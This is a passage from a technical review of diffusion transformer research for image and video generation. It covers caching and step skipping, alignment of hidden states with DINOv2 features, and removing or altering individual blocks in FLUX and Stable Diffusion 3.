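Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCache*, tested the steps of a 50-step video generation one at a time. They replaced the model's output at one step with its output from the step before, let the remaining steps run normally, and compared the result with the original video. Replacing an early step changed the video considerably, while replacing a late one changed it little. *Frequency-Aware Error-Bounded Caching for Accelerating Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar test on FLUX.1-schnell with 20 steps. The error fell from 48.6 at the first step to 13.5 at the fifth and 2.9 at the fifteenth, then rose slightly to 6.4 at the eighteenth.

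The early steps establish the layout, which is consistent with both results. But an error at the first step also has 19 more steps to grow. The curves therefore reflect both how much a step contributes and how long its errors have to grow.

The size of the change in the model's outputs between steps was a poor guide to how much reusing them would harm the video. Wang and colleagues found that outputs at neighbouring steps differ quite a lot late in sampling, where reuse does little harm. Most of this late difference was in the high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail and had little effect on the video. The low-frequency difference tracked the harm much better.

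Their cache estimates this difference by first running the model on a shrunken copy of the latents. It skips steps until the accumulated difference passes a threshold. With steps chosen this way, reuse and TaylorSeer had almost identical VBench scores on the video model Wan2.1-14B (83.52 and 83.54). Forecasting probably matters most when a fixed interval makes the cache skip steps at which the output is changing.

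Redundancy also depends on how the sampler runs. Reused features drift further from their true values as the reuse interval grows, and *CalibCache* (2026) notes that short schedules can make this worse. *RSTR* (2025) found larger caching errors when the guidance strength changed between steps, especially in the deeper blocks. Reuse also changes later inputs. According to *BWCache* (2025), feature changes become unpredictable once reuse begins, so a layer that looked redundant in a run without caching may not be redundant after several cached steps.

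### Differences between tokens

Zou and colleagues measured how far each token's features move between neighbouring steps and found that some moved about 2.5 times as far as the average. They also added the same amount of noise to one token at a time in the first layer, and the resulting error in the final output varied by more than a factor of 10. A token that hardly changes can therefore be a bad one to cache if attention spreads its error to many others. Similarly, features in shallow layers change less than those in deep layers, but their errors pass through every later layer.

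ToCa recomputes some tokens at each step and reuses cached features for the rest. It favours recomputing tokens that strongly influence other tokens, attend to many different words, or have not been recomputed recently. It also spreads the recomputed tokens across the image. With N = 3 and 70% of tokens cached, it reduced PixArt-α's computation by a factor of 1.93 and raised FID only from 28.09 to 28.33. On the video model OpenSora, reducing computation by a factor of 2.36 lowered the VBench score from 79.13 to 78.34.

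Attention contributed less to this result than the design suggests. When Zou and colleagues replaced the attention scores with random numbers and kept the other rules, FID barely changed, at 28.46. Attention to the text raised the CLIP score from 17.08 with random scores to 17.75. But the uncached model scored only 16.70 on the same prompts, so a higher CLIP score doesn't show that the cache preserved the original computation.

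Redundancy also exists between tokens within a single step. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Only 16 Tokens in One Timestep*, grouped tokens with similar features and found that tokens in the same group also change in similar ways over time, which clustering alone does not guarantee. Between full passes, their method computes one token per group and uses it to update the others. It cut FLUX's computation by a factor of 4.96 without lowering ImageReward.

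### Blocks that change little

Son and colleagues removed one block at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and compared the output with the original at every step. In their example image, one block mainly affected a corgi and another a sandwich, and the effects varied over time. They also compared each block's features across steps using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of features differ only by rotation and scale. Only a few blocks' features changed much at any one step. In the run they visualize, the important blocks shifted from deeper to shallower layers as sampling progressed.

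CorGi computes everything for the first fifth of the steps and then works in short intervals. At the start of each interval, it gives every block a contribution score, 1 − CKA, and reuses cached results for the blocks with the lowest scores. In one setting for FLUX.1-dev, it reuses 49 of the 57 blocks immediately after a full pass, then adds more as the interval continues. This doubles the speed and raises FID from 27.77 to 28.57. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2.08× speed-up raises FID from 20.01 to 21.45. In both models, a cached block also reuses the updates to its text tokens, so some of the information that text tokens receive from the image can be a few steps out of date without much harm.

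The name "contribution score" is misleading, because the score measures change over time. A block that adds the same vector at every step would score zero even if the image depended on that vector. The difference between change and contribution mattered in Son and colleagues' tests, where images got worse when some low-scoring blocks stayed cached indefinitely and improved when all blocks were refreshed at intervals. They also found that reusing a block's entire output overwrote what earlier blocks had just added to the residual stream and could make the image collapse. Reusing only the block's attention and feed-forward outputs kept the image stable.

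Wang and colleagues instead measured the distance between each block's input and output in Wan2.1-14B. Some blocks, which they call *pivotal*, changed their input substantially, and the others changed it little. Their cache reuses what the non-pivotal blocks last added. Adding this cache to whole-step skipping increased the speed-up from 2.15 to 2.63 times and lowered the VBench score from 83.52 to 83.43. The uncached model scored 83.62.

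This supports reusing the small updates, but it doesn't show that the model could work without them, because the cache still adds them to the residual stream. Testing that requires removing the blocks. How redundant a block is also depends on which other blocks are cached. *Frequency-Aware Error-Bounded Caching for Accelerating Diffusion Transformers* found that caching consecutive blocks in FLUX.1-schnell caused much larger errors than caching the same share of blocks scattered through the network.

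### Harm that quality scores miss

An image generated with caching can score well and still differ from the one the full model would have produced. The following results from Son and colleagues for FLUX.1-dev include LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 when they are identical. After the first steps, the BlockDance cache reuses the earlier blocks.

| Method | Speed-up | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | LPIPS from the full model's image |
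|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 30 steps | 1.00 | 27.77 | 1.08 | 0 |
| DeepCache | 1.26 | 26.24 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| BlockDance | 1.50 | 26.24 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| CorGi | 2.00 | 28.57 | 1.06 | 0.09 |

DeepCache has a slightly better ImageReward than the full model, but its images are the furthest from the originals. That may not matter to a user who wants a good picture, but it weakens the claim that the skipped computation was redundant, because the computation evidently affected which picture came out.

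General scores can also overlook small failures such as misspelled words. *Text Lives in the Guidance* (2026) used text-recognition software to check the words in images from Z-Image and Qwen-Image, because vision-language models tend to read malformed letters as correct. TaylorSeer reduced word accuracy in both. A modified cache recovered 91% of the loss in Z-Image and 73% in Qwen-Image.

At higher speed-ups, caching can damage whole objects. *SoftCache* (2026) shows FLUX images at a speed-up of about 5.2 in which one caching method produces a zebra with no head and another produces one with two. SoftCache competes with these methods, so its developers had an interest in choosing bad examples. But Son and colleagues report similar failures in their own system, CorGi, where longer caching intervals distorted objects or made them disappear. In one image, CorGi badly degraded a computer monitor.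 An extended version restored the monitor by recomputing attention in the cached blocks for only the small set of tokens most strongly linked to the prompt's main words.

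## Visual representations inside the layers (from 2024)

Caching experiments show how much a layer's features change, but not what the features contain. In training, a diffusion transformer only has to predict the velocity from a noisy input, but its hidden states come to contain information about what objects are in the image and which patches belong together. Researchers have found that pushing the hidden states towards the features of an image-recognition network makes training much faster, but they disagree about why.

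Most of the evidence comes from SiT, which has DiT's architecture but interpolates linearly between image and noise, as Stable Diffusion 3 does. SiT generates ImageNet pictures from class labels rather than text.

### What a probe can read

In *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), Yu, Kwak and colleagues probed a 28-block SiT after 7 million training steps. They averaged the hidden states of each image's tokens at one layer into a single vector, then trained a linear probe to predict the image's ImageNet class from it. *Linear probing accuracy* is the share of held-out images that the probe labels correctly.

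Accuracy peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly. Even at its peak, it was well below that of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last layers shift from class information to fine detail. Those layers may still encode the class in a form that a linear classifier on averaged tokens can't detect.

The prediction target also affects what a probe finds. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in models that work directly on pixels, the class was much easier to read when the model predicted the clean image than when it predicted the velocity. This may be because the velocity includes the noise, which the network then has to carry through to its output. When the inputs were DINOv2 features instead of pixels, the class was easy to read with either target.

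A probe of a class-conditional model can also succeed simply because the model receives the class label through AdaLN. Both that study and *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) therefore give the model an empty label during probing.

To compare SiT's features with DINOv2's more generally, Yu and colleagues used *CKNNA*, a variant of the CKA score from the caching experiments. Let K_ij be the inner product of one model's vectors for images i and j, minus the average for image i, and let L_ij be the same quantity for the other model. Then

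Align(K, L) = Σ K_ij · L_ij, over pairs where j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L))

The score is high when both models place the same images close together. With 10,000 images and k = 10, SiT's score with DINOv2 was higher than that of MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches, but lower than that of MoCov3, another encoder trained without labels. Larger models and longer training raised the score, but it stayed low even after 7 million steps.

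### Pushing a layer towards DINOv2

Yu and colleagues then added DINOv2's features to the training objective, a method they call *representation alignment*, or REPA. A frozen DINOv2 encodes the clean image into one vector y_n per patch. The SiT receives the noisy image, and a small network P maps its hidden state h_n for the same patch to a vector of DINOv2's size. Training minimizes

L = L_velocity − λ · (1/N) · Σ sim(y_n, P(h_n))

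where N is the number of patches, sim is usually cosine similarity and λ is 0.5. After training, P and DINOv2 are no longer needed, so generation costs the same as before.

With REPA at layer 8, the 28-block SiT reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps. Without it, the same model had an FID of 8.3 after 7 million steps, 17.5 times as many. Training time falls by a smaller factor because each step takes longer with REPA. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) reports 0.218 seconds per step with REPA and 0.168 without it for a 12-block SiT.

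REPA also improved CMMD from 1.279 to 1.067 in Wang and colleagues' runs. CMMD doesn't use FID's network, which was trained to classify ImageNet images and might lead FID to overstate REPA's benefit.

The best layer for alignment differed from the one that gave the best probing result. The table shows results for a 24-block SiT after 400,000 training steps, with probing accuracy measured at the aligned layer. Without alignment, the model's FID was 18.8.

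| Aligned layer | FID (lower is better) | Linear probing accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4 |
| 14 | 11.6 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1 |

Yu and colleagues propose that early alignment leaves more layers available for detail. When they compared encoders, however, better probing accuracy went with better images, and they took this as evidence that the benefit came from semantic content.

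### Alignment without an outside encoder

A SiT can also improve by learning from its own features. In *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that SiT's probing accuracy is higher at lower noise levels and rises with depth up to about layer 20. Their method, *self-representation alignment* (SRA), therefore trains an early layer on a noisier input to match a later layer on a less noisy version of the same input. The later layer belongs to a second copy of the model, whose weights are a moving average of those of the model being trained.

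For a 12-block SiT, aligning layer 3 with the copy's layer 8 lowered FID from 33.0 to 29.1. With equal noise for both copies, FID was 31.1, so depth accounts for about half of the gain and the lower noise for the rest. Aligning layer 3 with the copy's layer 3 worsened FID to 37.1. Aligning layer 4 with the copy's last layer gave 33.2, no better than the baseline, which fits the drop in probing accuracy near the end of the network.

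After 800 passes through ImageNet, the largest SiT with SRA reached an FID of 1.58 with guidance, close to REPA's 1.42. The difference is larger in short runs. When Wang and colleagues trained 12-block models for 400,000 steps without using guidance for sampling, SRA scored 28.8 and REPA 22.4. SRA's self-made target is poor at first, and its probing accuracy rose from 38.1% at 200,000 steps to 54.2% at 800,000. Alignment can therefore help without an outside encoder, but an outside encoder provides good features from the first step.

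### Global meaning or spatial structure

In *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders with better class information make better targets. They trained the largest SiT with REPA for 100,000 steps with each of 27 encoders as the target. An encoder's ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with FID (|r| = 0.26). Four measures of spatial structure correlated much more strongly with FID (|r| between 0.85 and 0.89).

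One of these measures, LDS, is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average between distant ones. The cutoff between nearby and distant patches is half the height of the patch grid. LDS is high when neighbouring patches resemble one another and differ from patches elsewhere in the image.

PE-Core-G, an encoder with 1.88 billion parameters, has 82.8% accuracy but gave an FID of 32.3. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller relative tuned for spatial tasks, has 53.1% accuracy but gave a better FID of 21.0. SAM2-S, a segmentation encoder with about 24% accuracy, also gave a better FID than PE-Core-G. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptors of local edges and gradients, improved training somewhat.

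Encoders differ in more than spatial structure, so a correlation across them can't isolate its effect. Singh and colleagues therefore also altered DINOv2's features directly, adding a multiple of its whole-image summary vector to every patch. As the multiple grew from 0 to 0.5, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5% and FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This is good evidence that more class information in the target doesn't guarantee better images. It is weaker evidence about the effect of spatial structure, because a large shared vector also makes the alignment loss easy to satisfy. A projection that outputs only this vector is already close to the target for every patch.

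iREPA, an improved version of REPA, subtracts much of the average patch vector from each patch and replaces the projection network with a small convolution. At 100,000 steps, this lowered FID from 19.1 to 17.0 with DINOv2 and from 32.4 to 18.2 with PE-Core-G. Since neither change adds information to the target, PE-Core-G's features must already have contained most of the useful structure, but the component shared across patches obscured it. The advantage shrinks with training. At 400,000 steps with DINOv2, FID was 7.76 for REPA and 7.52 for iREPA.

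Jiang and colleagues had found a strong link between probing accuracy and FID when they varied the layer that SRA used as its target. Both results can be right, because the layers of a model from which the class is easier to predict may also have better spatial structure. Global information may also help more through conditioning than through alignment. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) combines alignment with conditioning on a representation, and reports matching REPA's published FID in one twentieth of the steps.

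### A hierarchy that fills from the bottom

Wang and colleagues shifted attention from the encoder to what the diffusion model fails to learn without it. Comparing SiT directly with a deep DINOv2 layer can't reveal this, because most of a deep layer is predictable from the layers below. They therefore isolated the *increment*, the part that each layer adds:

1. They reduced every DINOv2 layer to 128 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance.
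2. They fitted a linear map to predict each layer from the measured layer below it. The increment is what the prediction missed, after rescaling.
3. They fitted another linear map to predict the increment from the hidden state of a frozen SiT, one token at a time, and tested it on new images.

R² measures the share of the increment's variance that the last map recovers. The best R² for the increment at DINOv2's layer 3 stayed near 0.2 throughout 400,000 steps of ordinary training, and for layers 9 and 12 it stayed below 0.05. The whole of layer 12 had a much higher R² of 0.18 because it repeats content from lower layers.

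Wang and colleagues call this *hierarchy filling* because denoising builds the lower levels of DINOv2's hierarchy but stalls near the top. "Filling" is too strong a word when a linear map recovers only a fifth of a level, but the contrast between lower and upper layers held for three model sizes and a second dataset of scenes.

They then turned R² into a *recoverability gap*, 1 − R²/R*², where R*² is the best score for any increment at any block and noise level. To test whether the gap predicts the benefit of alignment, they trained 14 short runs, each of which aligned one block of the 12-block SiT with one target taken from DINOv2. The gap ranked the runs almost in order of their improvement in FID (rank correlation 0.92). CKA ranked them nearly in reverse (−0.85), so alignment helped most where SiT resembled DINOv2 least. These are the results for increments aligned at block 6:

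| DINOv2 layer | Recoverability gap | Improvement in FID |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 21.3 |

The gap is little help in choosing where in SiT to apply the loss. For DINOv2's layer 12, the gap was nearly the same across SiT's blocks, but alignment improved FID by 9.1 at block 2, 21.3 at block 6 and 10.9 at block 10.

This account may be compatible with the one about spatial structure. In Wang and colleagues' visualizations, layer 3's increment shows edges and texture, while layer 12's shows large, coarse regions. SiT may therefore lack the grouping of patches into regions, which also raises an encoder's LDS.

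The training method RARE aligns the layer with the largest gap, gives more weight to tokens far from their target, and turns the loss off when progress stalls. It was compared with earlier methods on a 12-block SiT after 400,000 steps. One of those methods, HASTE, also aligns attention maps and stops early.

| Method | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 35.15 | 14.33 |
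| SRA | 28.84 | 10.47 |
| REPA | 22.39 | 6.69 |
| iREPA | 20.40 | 5.48 |
| HASTE | 18.99 | 5.00 |
| RARE | 18.02 | 4.46 |

Each result comes from one training run, and Wang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 as showing direction only. RARE's lead over HASTE without guidance is smaller than that. Its lead over iREPA is also weak evidence that the gap is a good way to choose layers, because on ImageNet the gap selects DINOv2's last layer, which REPA and iREPA already use. Aligning that layer in its 128-dimensional form, without RARE's weighting or early stop, gave the same FID as iREPA (20.40), so the gain came from the weighting and the early stop.

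The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that stopping alignment helps because, late in training, the model learns visual variation that the encoder discards, and alignment then hinders this learning. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) also uses outside features temporarily, but injects them into the network's computation instead of using them as a target.

### Readable information and used information

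Probes alone can't show that the later blocks use the class information. REPA is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence that such features can help a generator. But REPA trains a different network, so it doesn't show that an ordinary SiT relies on the class information a probe finds in it.

Readability and image quality can move in opposite directions, as they did when Yu and colleagues aligned deeper layers and in one of Wang and colleagues' runs. In Wang's run, alignment at block 6 reduced the gap for DINOv2's last layer from 0.92 to 0.44. After the team turned off the alignment loss at 250,000 steps, the gap rose to 0.64, so ordinary training didn't preserve everything that alignment had added. Yet this run finished with a better FID (19.3) than one that kept the loss on throughout (20.9).

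To test more directly whether the model uses this content, Wang and colleagues also nudged a frozen SiT's hidden state in the direction that made a DINOv2 increment easier to read, then measured the change in denoising loss. The effect had a statistically stable sign in 59 of 60 cases, while random directions and increments from the wrong images had almost no effect. The later blocks are therefore sensitive to this content. However, the size of the effect didn't predict which alignments would help, so sensitivity to a small nudge is a poor guide to what a model gains from thousands of training steps.

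### From class labels to text

Alignment helped in the few experiments with text, as it did on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues trained a 24-block MM-DiT on captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, and REPA lowered its FID from 6.05 to 4.73 with a 50-step sampler. In a similar test, Jiang and colleagues reported an FID of 5.86 without alignment, 4.60 with REPA and 4.85 with SRA. Wang and colleagues also found gains in a small MM-DiT, but its "text" was a class label expanded into four tokens. All of these models are much smaller than Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and were trained on much less data.

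Much of the evidence for the large models is observational. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) plotted the main directions of variation in the features of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In middle blocks, such as 8 and 12 in the Medium version and 16 and 20 in the Large one, the main objects and their layout stabilized within the first 30% of sampling. The older U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2 showed the same early structure in one of its later stages. Other researchers have extracted object masks and matching points between images from text-conditioned transformers. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) goes beyond observation in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, using an intervention that partly restores both probing accuracy and image quality.

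## Removing blocks to see which matter (from 2024)

Caching can't show whether an image needs a block's contribution, so researchers also remove blocks entirely. In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) did this for every block of FLUX.1-dev. They wanted to edit images by copying features from a source picture and needed to know which blocks to copy them in. A diffusion transformer's structure doesn't show this, because its blocks are all similar. In a U-Net, the earlier layers determine shape and colour and the deeper ones add finer detail, so an editor knows roughly where to intervene.

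### The vital blocks of FLUX.1

Each block adds an update to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove a block by passing its input straight to the next one. Text and image tokens both skip the block at every denoising step, and the rest of the network keeps its trained weights.

Avrahami and colleagues had ChatGPT write 64 prompts, each focused on one main object, and generated an image for each in 15 steps. Then they bypassed one block at a time and generated the images again from the same seeds. They define

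vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/64) · Σ d(image from the full model, image without block ℓ)

where the sum runs over the 64 prompts and d is the similarity of the two images according to DINOv2. A block is *vital* if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

Ten of the 57 blocks did: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. The list comes from the supplement to the conference version (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025, *Stable Flow*), which also repeats the ranking with three other similarity measures. The table lists each measure's top ten blocks in order of depth.

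| Similarity measure | First blocks | Last double-stream blocks | Middle blocks | Last blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv1 | 0, 1, 2 | 17, 18 | 25, 28 | 53, 54, 56 |
| CLIP | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 17, 18 | none | 53, 54, 56 |
| LPIPS | 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 | 17, 18 | none | 53, 54, 56 |

Eight blocks appear in every row, so the result depends little on the measure. Avrahami and colleagues conclude that vital blocks are spread through the network and that vitality has no simple relationship with position. In the table, though, their positions look somewhat more orderly. The eight blocks found in every row are at the start, at the end of the double-stream part and at the end of the network. The only two in between, 25 and 28, drop out when the measure is CLIP or LPIPS, and no block from 29 to 52 is vital under any measure.

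It is also uncertain which blocks near the threshold belong in the set, because the effect of removing a block varies between prompts. For most double-stream blocks, the supplement gives a variance in similarity of around 0.1. With 64 images, a block's average is therefore uncertain by about 0.04, while the averages for most blocks differ by less than 0.2. Removing many of the last 20 blocks has a more uniform effect, with a variance of only 0.03 to 0.04.

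The kind of damage also depends on which block is removed. FLUX produces only noise without block 0, but without block 18 it produces a clean image with a different layout and a different-looking subject. Removing block 56 mainly changes texture and fine detail. Removing a non-vital block, such as 5 or 52, changes the image only slightly.

The pattern is different in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where the vital blocks are 0, 7, 8 and 9, none of them late in the network. Removing block 7, 8 or 9 severely distorts the image. Removing block 1 makes only a modest difference, although it is the most vital block in FLUX by the DINOv2 score.

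### Block 18 and the change of block type

Block 18 ranks fourth in FLUX under all four measures, behind only the first three blocks. It is also the last double-stream block before the single-stream blocks, so it may convert text and image tokens into a form that their shared weights can handle. Removing it would then harm the image even if it held no special information about layout or identity.

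The high rank of block 17 fits this explanation. Stable Diffusion 3 is some evidence against it as a general explanation of vital mid-network blocks, because its blocks 7 to 9 are vital without any change of block type nearby. Removing blocks can't show whether the explanation is right for FLUX. A better test would replace block 18's update with its average over many prompts, which would preserve a general conversion but lose whatever is specific to one image. If this restored the original layout, conversion would be the likelier explanation.

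### Removing, zeroing and doubling

Bypassing a block removes its effect on the text and on the image together. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling MMDiT Blocks*, tried to separate a block's general importance from its use of the prompt. They gave the work a new title, *TexTailor*, in a later version. They made three changes, each to one block at a time:

1. They removed the block, as Avrahami and colleagues had done.
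2. They disabled its text by replacing the text hidden states with zeros.
3. They enhanced its text by multiplying the text hidden states by 2.

The tests covered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (38 blocks), FLUX.1-dev (57) and Qwen-Image (60). The first version used 333 prompts about colour, number and spatial relations, and the later version used 633 prompts with five random seeds. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether the bicycle was blue. DINOv2 and CLIP measured how much each image differed from the unmodified model's.

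Removing blocks 0 to 5 or the last blocks affected all three models much more than removing middle blocks. This agrees with the eight stable blocks in *Stable Flow*, except for the pair where the block type changes. Zeroing the text did more damage than removing the whole block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks, and did less damage late in the network. Doubling the text in some of the earlier blocks made colours and spatial relations more accurate than in the unmodified model.

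Qwen-Image changed only marginally when Li and colleagues removed a block or doubled its text. They attribute this to the model's stronger basic ability. A model that already gets most prompts right has little room to improve, which would also explain the small effect of doubling, but not that of removal.

### What zeroing and doubling change

Li and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on the text condition than on any single block. But zeroing the text states at a block affects more of the network than removing the block does, because, as they describe it, the altered states continue into the following blocks. In FLUX, zeroing at block 5 therefore takes the accumulated text away from 52 blocks, while zeroing at block 50 takes it away from only seven. Removing block 5 leaves the prompt available to all the other blocks. Even if every block used the text equally, zeroing would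 look more harmful than removal, and more harmful at early blocks than at late ones.

Zeroing also leaves the text tokens in attention. AdaLN turns a vector of zeros into just the shift term, so all text tokens enter the block with identical content, and image tokens still attend to them. As with the zeroed pooled embedding, some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing words.

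The small effect of late zeroing has several possible explanations. The image tokens may already have absorbed what they need from the prompt, or the text tokens may hold little of the prompt by then. *Prompt Reinjection* finds that the prompt's meaning fades from the text tokens with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX.1. The text tokens may also recover some content after zeroing, since *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* finds that some text-side tokens take an object's identity from the image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the pooled embedding also continues to supply a summary of the prompt.

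Doubling is odder than it looks. Doubling a vector also doubles the standard deviation that layer norm divides it by, so

LN(2c) = LN(c)

If Li and colleagues scale the text before the block's layer norm, as their formulas suggest, the block's attention receives the same text queries, keys and values as before, because the layer norm removes the scaling. The residual stream does change. If c is a text token before doubling and u is the update the block adds to it, the token leaves the block as 2c + u instead of c + u. After the next layer norm, 2c + u is the same as c + u/2, so doubling halves the weight of this block's change to the text and roughly halves the weight of later changes. On this reading, doubling keeps the earlier text from being overwritten but doesn't directly make the image tokens attend to it more. It would then be similar to the method in *Prompt Reinjection*, which puts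 early text states back into later blocks.

### TexTailor: scaling the text in a few blocks

Li and colleagues turned the third experiment into a method that needs no training. It multiplies the text states by 1.5 instead of 2, in four or five blocks spread over the region where doubling had helped: 3, 9, 15 and 21 in Stable Diffusion 3.5; 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 in FLUX; and 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 in Qwen-Image. Only two of these FLUX blocks, 2 and 17, are vital in *Stable Flow*'s sense, so a block can be a good place to scale the text even if the image doesn't depend on it.

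The table gives GenEval scores in percent. For counting, the method scales only the words for the number and the object.

| Category | SD 3.5 Large | with scaling | FLUX.1-dev | with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 66.4 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 68.3 |
| Single object | 94.4 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Two objects | 89.4 | 96.7 | 82.6 | 89.1 |
| Counting | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Colours | 80.6 | 86.5 | 77.1 | 77.4 |
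| Position | 23.3 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 34.8 |
| Colour attribution | 47.5 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The overall score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 66.42 to 71.63, and about half of that gain came from better position scores. The colour attribution score barely changed. Scaling the whole prompt lowered counting scores in all three models, for instance from 63.8 to 60.0 in FLUX.

On T2I-CompBench, the colour score rose from 0.728 to 0.805 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.732 to 0.780 in FLUX and from 0.855 to 0.868 in Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.397 to 0.456, a larger gain than in FLUX. Image quality stayed about the same in FLUX and Qwen-Image but fell slightly in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the aesthetic score dropped from 6.10 to 5.94. The gains in FLUX persisted at every guidance strength that Li and colleagues tried, so the method does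 more than reproduce the effect of stronger guidance.

How much the choice of blocks matters is less certain. Li and colleagues repeated the scaling in FLUX with other choices of block and with factors below 1:

| Change to the text in FLUX | Colour | Shape | 2D spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| × 1.5 in the five chosen blocks | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| × 1.5 in five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
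| × 1.5 in all blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |
| × 0.9 in the vital blocks | 0.689 | 0.440 | 0.261 |
| × 0.7 in the vital blocks | 0.316 | 0.265 | 0.110 |

Compared with scaling the chosen blocks, scaling five random blocks gives more than half of the gain in colour and spatial relations, but less than a third of the gain in shape. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the block-by-block analysis. In a separate run that varied the number of blocks, scaling one block produced about four fifths of the gain in shape that scaling five produced.

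The result of scaling all blocks is weak evidence that the other blocks are bad places to scale, because the factors may accumulate in the residual stream. If they do, scaling 57 times by 1.5 multiplies the early text by about ten billion, and all later updates to it become negligible. Scaling five times by 0.7 would shrink the early text to 17% of its size relative to later updates. Both collapses, and the success of scaling a single block, fit the idea that the method works by changing how long the early text persists.

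### Removing several blocks at once

Testing blocks one at a time can't show which ones can be removed together. Suppose two blocks can each supply the same information. Removing either one would change nothing, so both would look dispensable, but removing both would destroy the image. Later blocks may also perform some of a missing block's computation, because they read the same residual stream. In both cases, a low vitality score understates what a block does in the intact model.

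Li and colleagues removed FLUX blocks 30, 40 and 50 together and skipped part of the guidance computation. They combined both changes with TeaCache, a caching method, and timed 400 prompts on an NVIDIA 4090. FLUX took 36.8 seconds per image on its own, 26.6 with TeaCache, and 24.5 with TeaCache and both changes. Adding the changes to TeaCache lowered HPSv2, the human-preference score, only from 28.90 to 28.86. The images differed in detail but still matched their prompts.

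This is an easy case, since all three blocks come from the long stretch where *Stable Flow* found nothing vital, and they are ten blocks apart. Removing consecutive blocks may well do more harm, as caching them did in FLUX.1-schnell. The result supports the view that these three blocks can be removed together, but it provides little evidence about the other 44 non-vital blocks.

### Swapping words instead of zeroing them

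A gentler way to withhold information from a block is to feed it text from a similar prompt. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* to find where a model brings in particular subjects and styles. The neutral version of "the Batman walking through a desert", for example, is "a character walking through a desert". They first rank the blocks by how much the words of interest contribute to the attention output for the image tokens, counting the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Then they give the top K blocks the neutral text and check whether Batman disappears from the image.

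In PixArt-α, which uses cross-attention, withholding an artist's name from four blocks made the style unrecognizable for about 80% of artists. Van Gogh's name had to be withheld from about 12 blocks, and Picasso's from six to eight. In FLUX, places, celebrities and copyrighted characters disappeared more readily than animals did, so FLUX seems to add animals through more of its blocks. Sana, another cross-attention model, concentrated such knowledge in a narrow group of blocks.

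The neutral text is the kind of input the model was trained on, so the loss of Batman is better evidence of missing information than the damage from zeros is. Swapping the text locates that information most precisely in PixArt-α, where every block reads the same encoder output and the swap affects only the chosen blocks. In FLUX, the effects of swapping or zeroing a text state can carry over into later blocks.

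### Meaning early, detail late?

Li and colleagues conclude from their curves that earlier blocks handle meaning and later ones handle fine detail, which would partly match the order researchers knew from the U-Net. *Stable Flow*'s pictures for blocks 18 and 56 of FLUX seem to fit this pattern. However, when Li and colleagues removed late blocks, the accuracy of colours and spatial relations also fell in all three of their models. If those blocks only refined texture, removing them should not have changed the colour of a blue bicycle. Accuracy may have fallen because removing blocks near the output damages the image generally, but then the test doesn't show what those blocks normally do.

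Li and colleagues have since dropped their finer claim about attributes. In January, they reported that earlier blocks favoured colour and spatial relations and later blocks favoured number, and they used blocks 26, 29, 33 and 36 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for prompts about number. The later version of their paper uses one early set of blocks for every attribute, on the grounds that the attributes behave alike. *FreeFlux*, which tests how much each FLUX layer relies on position, also finds that the layers' roles don't simply follow depth.

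These experiments also don't separate the effect of a block's depth from the effect of timing, because the researchers bypassed or altered a block at every denoising step. Early steps settle the layout, so a block that matters mainly in those steps will seem to control layout wherever it sits in the stack. Removing block 18 or block 56 during only some of the steps would show whether its effect depends on when it is removed.

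The claim is better supported for early blocks than for late ones. In all three models, changes to the text have the largest effects in roughly the first third of the network, although zeroing exaggerates the difference because its effects carry forward into later blocks. The evidence for late blocks comes mostly from how FLUX's images look without its last block. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has no vital block after block 9, so it provides no comparable example.

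## Text encoders, padding and template tokens (from 2025)

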